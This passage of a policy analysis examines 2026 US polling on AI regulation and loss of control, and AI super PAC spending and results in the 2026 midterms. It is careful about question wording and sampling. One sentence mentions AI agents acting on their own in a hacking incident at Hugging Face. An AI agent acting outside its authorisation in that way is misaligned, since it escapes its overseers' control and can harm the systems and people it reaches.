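| Standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% |
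| Standards or a ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% |

Most Republicans would therefore rather have a ban than no rules, but few would choose a ban if standards were available. Yet 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it, which is close to what the ban would do. The ban would apply sooner, to anything more powerful than existing systems, and was described with the words "ban" and "illegal". The question also described the standards as stopping models from "evading human control", so respondents could choose safety without giving up the technology. The main dispute among experts is whether any standard could do that, but the question was worded as if one could.

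Campaigners who cite the 83% as Republican support for a prohibition overstate that support. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is consistent with the forced-choice results.

The Future of Life Institute published its own poll in October 2025, alongside the statement that Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed. The research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October, recruiting them by text message and from a panel. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI at least until it was proven safe and controllable, including 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI, which said that supporters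 expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. Most people had probably not thought much about superhuman AI before, so their answers may partly reflect that description.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) has only a few results by party. "Heavily regulated development" was the most popular approach among both Democrats and Republicans. But Republicans made up 47% of the people content to let superhuman AI go ahead under current conditions, a larger share than in the sample as a whole.

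Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed more than the poll supports when he said in Hardin's announcement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." Only 5% chose development "as quickly as possible", but the other 95% included people who were unsure and roughly one in ten who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes.

### Why the parties look further apart in other polls

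The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found a much wider gap between the parties. It surveyed about 1,300 adults in each of two rounds in 2026, most of them the same people, using a probability panel, which recruits members at random instead of letting them sign up. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June and July, those shares were 80% and 58%. The rise among all adults, from 65% to 68%, was too small to rule out chance, and the rise among Republicans may also have been due to chance.

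Much of the difference between a gap of 22 points in one survey and gaps of one to five points in another comes from what the pollsters asked. Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record when Republicans were running the government. A Republican who likes Trump has a reason to say that the government has done about the right amount, as 31% did, and a Democrat has a reason to say that it has not. Regulation has also divided the parties for decades, while an off switch has no such history.

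In the AI Policy Institute's results, the gap between the parties depended heavily on the question. Republicans and Democrats were one point apart on whether to wait until smarter-than-human AI can be controlled before building it, and 17 points apart on whether to prefer a ban to no regulation. The same people answered both questions, so differences in sampling cannot explain why the gaps differ.

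| Question | Pollster and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build AI smarter than humans until companies can control it | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| Guarantee an off switch | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Prefer a ban to no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 73% | 56% | 17 |
| Regulate AI more strictly | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 80% | 61% | 19 |
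| Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |

The Reuters/Ipsos figures are for registered voters and come from 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a report by a Taiwanese news outlet.

Sampling may still account for some of the difference between surveys. People who join opt-in panels for small rewards sometimes answer without reading the questions, and careless answers make groups look more alike than they are. The AI Policy Institute gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

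The results by age are another reason for caution. In the institute's survey, concern about AI was lowest among voters under 35 (41%) and highest among those aged 65 and over (73%). Annenberg found the reverse when it asked about AI's effect on the country, with 47% of adults under 30 expecting a negative effect, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But opt-in sampling may not explain the difference. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll from May of 1,002 registered voters drawn at random from a voter file. In that poll, 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, compared with 88% of the oldest voters. Young people may both dislike AI and distrust regulation.

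That Fox News poll found only a small party gap on the same question. Protecting the public came first for 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans. The parties divided more sharply on working with other countries, which six in ten Democrats favoured, while six in ten Republicans preferred that the United States act alone.

Other surveys also show the split over foreign policy. The AI Policy Institute found Republicans 11 points more supportive than Democrats of limiting AI exports to adversaries, its widest party gap on a single proposal to restrict AI. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a September Politico poll in which many Americans, and Trump's voters in particular, wanted to keep a lead over China even though they recognised serious risks. Bannon and Bernie Sanders disagreed about China in much the same way when they shared a stage that month.

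The preference for staying ahead has limits. In December 2025 Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, although Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose rapid development.

### Republicans were once the more worried party

For years, Pew Research Center has asked respondents whether they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they were. By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a reposted extract from Pew's analysis. The headline of Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* also says that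 the parties' "views on regulation differ".

In Pew's surveys, Republicans stopped being more concerned about AI than Democrats in the same month that Marjorie Taylor Greene and Bannon were attacking the moratorium. This does not fit the idea that populist warnings made Republican voters more worried than Democrats. A year later, in the AI Policy Institute's survey, 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Because the pollster and sample were different, the nine-point gap is only a rough guide to what had changed.

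The change of president may explain the trend. Republicans who distrusted the government under Biden had reason to distrust its handling of a new technology, and Democrats had the same reason after January 2025. Pew's question covers any use of AI in daily life, so a person could answer "concerned" because of chatbots in schools or fake videos without thinking about loss of control.

In April 2025, shortly before the House passed the moratorium, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked about something closer to loss of control. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, reports that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. It also reports that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict government regulation.

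The researchers concluded that the parties were "of one mind" on regulation, which overstates their agreement, since they differed by 12 points. The researchers also reported that party made no significant difference after adjusting for race, education, age, ideology and other characteristics. But conservatives are mostly Republicans and liberals are mostly Democrats, so adjusting for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties. The researchers' finding that majorities of both parties wanted strict rules is more reliable, and it agrees with what Hatz and colleagues found among local officials in 2023.

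*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) used an experiment to learn which features of regulation people value. In December 2025, the researchers surveyed about 14,200 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, including 2,012 Americans. Each person compared pairs of imaginary proposals. A proposal might aim at safety or at innovation, put the government or companies in charge, and apply nationally or internationally. These features varied randomly and independently, so the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

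Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation, an effect about four times as large as either of the others. Americans also preferred safety and government control, but had no clear preference between national and international rules, perhaps because American opinion on the subject is divided, as Fox News found.

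Left-right ideology did not change these preferences. But the researchers found this by pooling respondents from seven countries, and being on the left in China or Brazil is not the same as being an American Democrat. They also asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war, not about systems that escape control. The study is good evidence that Americans put safety before innovation, but it does not establish that Republicans and Democrats agree.

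### Before and after Trump called the risk a hoax

If voters take their opinions from leaders they trust, Trump's posts of 14 September 2026 should have made Republicans less worried about AI. One comparison suggests that they did. In a YouGov (2026) poll conducted between 29 May and 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked a similar question between 24 and 28 September, and 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The gap between the parties had grown from five points to 22.

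A gap that large in the September poll is unlikely to be due to chance. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel, with margins of error of 4.7 points for Republicans and 4.3 for Democrats. But the two pollsters recruit people in different ways and worded their questions differently, which could have produced some of the change. In a Fox News poll from early 2026, Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to say that AI was moving too fast, so Trump's posts did not create the gap.

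By contrast, *Trump and AI* (2026) found that 73% of Republicans prioritised safety most in AI, while 18% prioritised innovation. The online poll surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, the two days after the posts. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of how he handled AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure.

The large number of unsure Republicans may mean that many had not rallied to the president on AI, even though he had just posted about it repeatedly. It may also mean that they had no firm opinion of his policy, and people without one are the most likely to follow him later. Two days may be too short to see such an effect.

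By the end of the month, human control of AI was still not a partisan question. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Republicans could think AI was moving at a reasonable speed and still want people to control it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, who said in an interview that AI would keep progressing but that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

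Trump had already called the danger of AI a hoax. On 29 September, he met technology executives at the White House and said that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Republican voters had heard both statements by the time Reuters and Ipsos began their poll the next day. A third of Republicans said that the administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, 商傳媒 reported.

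### When a question names Trump

Political scientists call this kind of signal an elite cue. The best way to measure its effect is an experiment in which only a random half of the sample learns the leader's position before answering. A pollster who tells everyone the leader's position cannot separate support for the policy from loyalty to the leader.

ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) has this problem because three of its ten questions associated Trump with the policy. Morning Consult interviewed 750 Republican voters between 8 and 10 May for Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that opposed the moratorium. In one question, the pollster said that Trump, speaking on Fox News, had called for safeguards against "uncontrolled AI agents" that could undermine the economy, and 89% of Republicans agreed with him. In another, 77% backed government testing of advanced systems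 before release, a plan the pollster said the president was "considering".

Republicans also supported testing when the question didn't mention Trump. When the group offered three approaches, 71% wanted the law to require independent security tests for the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary tests by companies and 12% wanted no testing standards. The questions differ too much to calculate how much support Trump's name added. His name may have mattered more on China. In the same poll, 77% of Republicans said they would support Trump negotiating an agreement that forced China to accept "American rules" on AI. A month later, when the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards with other countries without mentioning Trump, 49% of Republicans were in favour. The first question named Trump and also described a US victory over China, so either could have raised support.

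The AI Policy Institute's survey offers weak evidence that cues also affect Democrats. When told that White House officials were considering a formal safety review for advanced models, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported one. Another question didn't mention the White House and offered a choice between a similar review and "light-touch" oversight; 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans chose the review. Democrats may have been wary of a policy that came from Trump's staff. But the question format also differed, and a bill in Congress to require safety tests had the support of 72% of voters in each party.

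### State laws and data centres

Few voters shared Republican leaders' wish to override state AI laws. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 16% of all voters and 20% of Republicans said that states should not be allowed to regulate AI. Of all voters, 20% would let states set their own rules, and 50% would let them do so until Congress passes a federal law.

The institute added the last two groups and reported that 70% wanted states to keep some authority. But if the 50% meant that state rules should end once Congress acts, the same answers show that 66% would accept preemption under a federal law, including 67% of Republicans. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act could cite the 66% as fairly as its opponents could cite the 70%. Voters clearly rejected the 2025 approach of blocking state rules with no federal rules in place.

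Annenberg's results from February and March fit this reading. When asked who should lead AI regulation, 52% of adults chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and a third were unsure. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to choose the federal government (47% to 57%), but no more likely to choose the states. When a Fox News poll offered more options in December 2025, the technology industry came first with 28%, just ahead of the states and Congress, and only 11% chose the president.

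Republican opinion changed most on data centres. The share of Republicans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 39% in Annenberg's first round of interviews in 2026 to 54% in June and July. Opposition rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 49% to 61% among all adults. The increase among all adults was far too large to be chance, unlike the small rise in demand for regulation. Between winter and summer, Republican opposition to data centres grew much more clearly than Republican support for regulating AI. The usual complaints about data centres concern electricity, water and land, which have little to do with losing control of AI.

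Later polls with different questions about data centres found Republicans closely divided. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) cited September polling that put Republican opposition at 47%. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 43% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats supported limits on construction.

Even opposition to local data centres depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning them and allowing them with no rules on their AI, and 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with safety rules, transparency and retraining for workers, support for the ban fell to 38%. Some opponents may therefore have been objecting to uncontrolled AI as well as to the buildings. But because the second alternative also included retraining, it is unclear which promises reduced support for the ban.

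### How high loss of control ranks

The share of Americans who worry about catastrophe varies widely with the question. At the end of September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In the Politico poll, 63% saw a "real possibility" that AI could destroy humanity. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. But in an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% called the risk of human extinction high.

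These answers are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably be concerned about it, call it a real possibility and deny that the risk is high. The October poll is the most useful for judging how people rank their worries, because it asked the same question about several dangers. The share who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for AI eliminating many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% for greater inequality. Extinction came last, as existential risk had in the Seismic Foundation's earlier research.

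In October, 24% of Republicans were worried about extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. This gap was wider than the one UMass Amherst had found 18 months earlier, when it asked whether AI would threaten humanity's future. But the October question set a higher bar, so the wider gap may not mean that the parties had moved apart.

Extinction is the most extreme outcome of losing control, and two of the other answers may include milder ones. Hacking could mean criminals using AI or AI agents acting on their own, as they did at Hugging Face. 55% of Republicans saw a high risk that people will become unable to decide anything without AI, which is close to the passive loss of control that some researchers describe. Asking only about extinction would miss voters who fear these milder outcomes, but counting everyone who feared hacking would include many who were thinking of criminals.

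Other pollsters asked people to compare AI risks directly. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the tech-friendly right, published research in which voters had to choose whether economic disruption or AI "falling out of human control" worried them more, and they leaned towards economic disruption (*Americans want to feel in control of AI*). Quinnipiac found that people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening them.

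Voters' most consistent worry about AI is jobs. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters called AI a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for foreign competition, 73% for large companies and 60% for illegal immigration. When Josh Hawley talked to conservatives about truck drivers in 2025, he seems to have raised a concern they shared. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving vehicles. He also mentioned *The Terminator* and said of AI, "I don't know where it's going to land."

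The AP-NORC poll is the exception, because keeping AI under human control scored about as high as protecting workers. But the pollsters asked what the government should prioritise, not what was likely to happen. People can want the government to guard against a disaster they think is unlikely, much as they want nuclear plants inspected. That makes human control a popular promise for a politician in either party, even if few voters would choose a candidate because of it.

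### Which party voters trust

Neither party had a secure advantage on AI before the midterms. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans had a small edge on which party voters trusted to handle the issue. The poll was published on 15 September, the day after Trump's posts, so it could hardly have captured any reaction to them. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. Trump's posts may have reduced trust in his party, but two pollsters using different methods could get results this far apart even if opinion had not changed.

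In the AP-NORC poll at the end of the month, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. Although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, the Democrats had only a two-point lead. Only about half of the people in each party thought their own party would handle AI better.

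## Campaign money and the 2026 midterm results

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, in the first general election in which the AI industry and its critics spent heavily. The donors were divided over regulation, but both sides gave money to Republicans. Most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost, whichever side had paid for the advertisements. Republicans with no AI money behind them also lost across the country, so these losses may not reflect voters' views on AI.

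### The two networks and their donors

Each camp works through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation under a single national law. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. The Texas Tribune (2026) names another backer, Joe Lonsdale, who debated Joe Allen in Dallas. The network backs Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission.

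Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started some months later to oppose Leading the Future. It also has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Chris Stewart, a former Republican representative from Utah, leads Defending Our Values, according to the newsletter Citation Needed.

Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, according to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic had stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. But federal filings in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) show that Public First Action provided about 94% of the $8.41 million the Republican arm had raised by the end of September. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash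 piles up* (2026) noted, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Anthropic's money reached the campaigns.

*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), which added up filings on election day, reports that AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, with $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans. Gage uses a different tracker and gives a total of $72.3 million. The totals probably differ because the two count different committees. By Gage's figures, groups that want more regulation outspent the industry's side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

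Defending Our Values accounted for $7.88 million of that spending. Public First spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, on a single Democrat, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on large AI developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June primary for a congressional seat in New York City. Bores lost, but the industry donors who opposed him gained very little. Fortune (2026) reported that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and afterwards promised to pursue the same agenda.

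The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and became more cautious afterward. By late October, Sledge found, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

### Republicans backed by the safeguards network

Republican candidates backed by Public First did well in the primaries. CNBC reported over the summer that the network had backed candidates in 11 races and that all but Bores had won. Like Doug Fiefia's win in Utah, these results suggest that supporting AI safeguards did not keep candidates from winning Republican primaries.

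In November at least four of the Republicans Defending Our Values had supported lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. The four had received about 60% of the money the group spent supporting candidates. Gage compiled the election results from the Associated Press's calls and reports in Fortune and Semafor.

Gage calls Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the exception. He may not be the only one, because the group also supported Celeste Maloy, Kevin Hern and John Cowan, whom Gage lists as neither winners nor losers. It is also hard to conclude much about AI from Ricketts's victory. Defending Our Values spent $263,000 on his primary campaign. The cryptocurrency industry then spent $13.5 million, about fifty times as much, against his independent opponent, Dan Osborn. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*,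 thinks the industry opposed Osborn because Ricketts sits on the Senate Banking Committee.

The timing of the spending also makes it hard to blame the network for the four defeats. Defending Our Values had paid out $7.77 million by 30 September, and it spent $7.88 million on candidates over the whole cycle, so it can have spent little in the last five weeks. White reported that the money for Marques went to his primary. The group helped these candidates win their nominations but gave them little help in the general election.

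Public First's Democrats did much better. Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California all won. Wiener wrote SB 1047, the vetoed California bill on catastrophic harm from AI. The simplest explanation is that voters were choosing between parties. If they had been rewarding support for AI safeguards, the network's Republicans should have benefited too.

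### Republicans backed by the industry

Leading the Future backed Republicans in three close general-election races, and all three lost. It spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Estimates range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million, depending on which filings and committees the reporter counted. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who defeated her, called her "Data Center Darline." The network's winning candidates all ran in safe seats, except Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat in Florida.

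An allied group, Alliance for a Better Future, supported four Republican candidates for the Senate who also lost.

| Republican | Race | Group | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos De La Cruz | Texas 35th | Defending Our Values | $1.49 million | Lost |
| Rhett Marques | Alabama 2nd | Defending Our Values | $960,000 | Lost |
| Alex Mealer | Texas 9th | Defending Our Values | $905,000 | Lost |
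| Scott Singer | Florida 25th | Defending Our Values | $857,000 | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts | Nebraska, Senate | Defending Our Values | $263,000 | Won |
| Darline Graham | South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | $3.2–4.8 million | Lost |
| Aaron Flint | Montana 1st | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout | North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Lost |
| Mike Rogers | Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Just over $1 million | Lost |
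| Susan Collins | Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 | Lost |
| Ashley Hinson | Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 | Lost |
| Roger Marshall | Kansas, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $81,000 | Lost |

The groups' names do not reliably indicate what the candidates they backed thought about AI. A pro-AI group spent more on Rogers than on anyone else it backed in the table, although he had called for the country to slow down AI development. Collins had co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium. In Florida's 25th district, the network that wants light regulation supported the Democrat, Moskowitz, while the one that wants safeguards supported his Republican opponent, Singer. Donors choose candidates for many reasons, including their chance of winning and their seats on useful committees.

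Win rates are no better a guide to power, because a group can raise its rate by backing favourites. By CNBC's count, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future had backed won their primaries. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake reached a success rate of about 92% mostly by winning races in which its candidate was already the favourite. It won all 74 of those, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

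### The national swing

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Friedman (2026), in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, cited an NBC projection that the party would hold at least 258, its largest total since 1993. He also counted at least seven Senate seats that changed hands, including in Texas, South Carolina and Kansas. In a year like that, a Republican in a close race was likely to lose with or without AI money.

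AI groups spent millions of dollars on Graham in South Carolina and only $81,000 on Marshall in Kansas, but Democrats took both seats. Marques also lost in Alabama's 2nd district, although the safeguards network supported him and the district's new boundaries favoured his party.

The same problem affects the election's most impressive record, which belongs to two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. Both spent money to defeat candidates they considered friendly to the industry. Gage, drawing partly on Politico's post-election article about "AI doomers", credits them with 11 victories in 11 attempts. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 victories were over ten people. Nine were Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, whose loss cannot be explained by a swing to the Democrats. Although it is only one race, his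 defeat is the best evidence on the list that such attacks can work.

"Doomers" also describes these two groups poorly. According to Gage, they believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Their donors include teachers' unions, Democratic Party supporters and employees of AI companies. Their politics are closer to those of Josh Hawley's speech about "tech titans" than to those of the researchers who fear that nobody will control AI.

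Several journalists gave AI a larger part in the result. Chow wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. This is plausible, since candidates in close contests talked about data centres constantly. But showing it would require comparing Republicans whom AI groups supported or attacked with other Republicans in similar districts, and finding that the first group did worse. A list of winners and losers cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the overall swing. In July, before the swing was clear, Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that candidates were not definitively winning or losing on AI alone.

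### What the advertisements said

The AI industry's super PACs mostly avoided the subject of AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, that called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune reported that the advertisement did not mention AI explicitly and came closest when it praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China". Fortune (2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups in the Illinois Democratic primaries promised to fight Trump and only occasionally alluded to their own industries. However, an advertisement for Marshall in Kansas openly promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit".

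Candidates' own advertising was much more hostile to the industry. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found what it calls "tech accountability" messages in 136 races for Congress and governorships, from 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. Mary Peltola, a Democrat running for the Senate in Alaska, told voters that data centres were raising their bills. Other Democrats attacked opponents for taking money from AI super PACs, or pointed to the technology companies that had helped pay for Trump's White House ballroom.

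Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep attacking the industry, so it had a reason to find a large number, but its method was fairly careful. Staff searched the captions of broadcast advertisements for phrases such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online". They also went through the public advertising libraries of Meta and Google, although Google's allows searches only by advertiser.

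None of those phrases refers to superintelligence or to AI systems that people cannot stop, so the study could have missed an advertisement entirely about loss of control. Tech Oversight did find candidates "warning of AI's dangers", but that could mean anything from fake videos to extinction. A few candidates may have campaigned on loss of control, but it was clearly not a main theme, and the campaigns had probably tested their messages on voters before paying to broadcast them.

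Shortly before the vote, Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the AI super PACs had pulled back from contested races because the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". He did mention the fear of extinction, but he put it last, where catastrophe also ranked in the opinion polls.

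### Data centre measures and the exit poll

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry lost 40, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. Residents of Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in the city's charter, and those of Perry, Ohio, placed limits on companies seeking tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

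Such a lopsided result is hard to attribute to the national swing, because people were voting on a building rather than a party, and they rejected it almost everywhere. But the 41 places do not represent the country, since measures usually reach the ballot where opponents are already organised or a company has proposed a site.

The votes also do not measure fear of superintelligence. A resident may object to a data centre's noise, water use or effect on electricity bills, but be content for a company to train the same model in the next county. Someone who fears superintelligence might also vote for the ban, because large models need large data centres, but ballots do not record voters' reasons. A ban in Edgewater would be a poor way to stop AI developers, because it leaves them free to build elsewhere.

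NBC's exit poll has a similar weakness. According to a Politico report that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about electricity prices, one afraid of extinction, and a construction worker who wanted the data centre built would all have given the same answer. Calling something a major factor is also easy, because voters can have several. The poll is decent evidence that AI had become something people thought about when they voted, which would have been surprising two years earlier.

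### Whether Democrats own the issue

By November, more than four Democratic campaigns had used the message for every Republican one. Mathis (2026), in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, attributed the Democrats' victories partly to promises to rein in AI companies. Tech Oversight found the message in 74% of the districts that the party's House campaign committee had targeted as possible gains. It compared the strategy with the party's 2018 strategy, when Democrats gained 41 House seats by accusing Republicans of helping health insurers at the public's expense.

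To own the issue in John Petrocik's sense, a party needs voters' trust as well as advertising. In September, AP-NORC found Democrats only two points ahead of Republicans on trust to handle AI. The exit poll does not show whether the campaign changed voters' minds. People can vote against the party in power over data centres without expecting its opponents to regulate AI well.

There is some evidence that Democrats took up the subject late. Tech Oversight says that the party and its allies ran just two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024, and that the volume in 2026 would have shocked political experts even in January. Sanders did not propose his ban on superintelligence until September. This shows that the party's campaigns changed quickly, but it is weak evidence about its leaders, who may have been slow because they lacked interest, because they were mindful of Silicon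 Valley donors or because voters did not yet care. Tech Oversight apparently had doubts about them. Even while predicting victory, it urged Democrats to give up "Silicon Valley fundraisers, and light-touch approaches", and said that returning to them would betray their campaign promises.

Some Democrats have industry ties that would make those promises awkward. Think Big exists to elect Democrats who are acceptable to Leading the Future. It spent more than $700,000 on Dan Koh in a Massachusetts primary and also helped Moskowitz. Leading the Future, which told Politico that "2028 will show who actually cares", finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

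Most Democrats promised in their advertisements to make technology companies pay for electricity and to end favours for the companies' owners. A party could do both without affecting the development of superintelligence.
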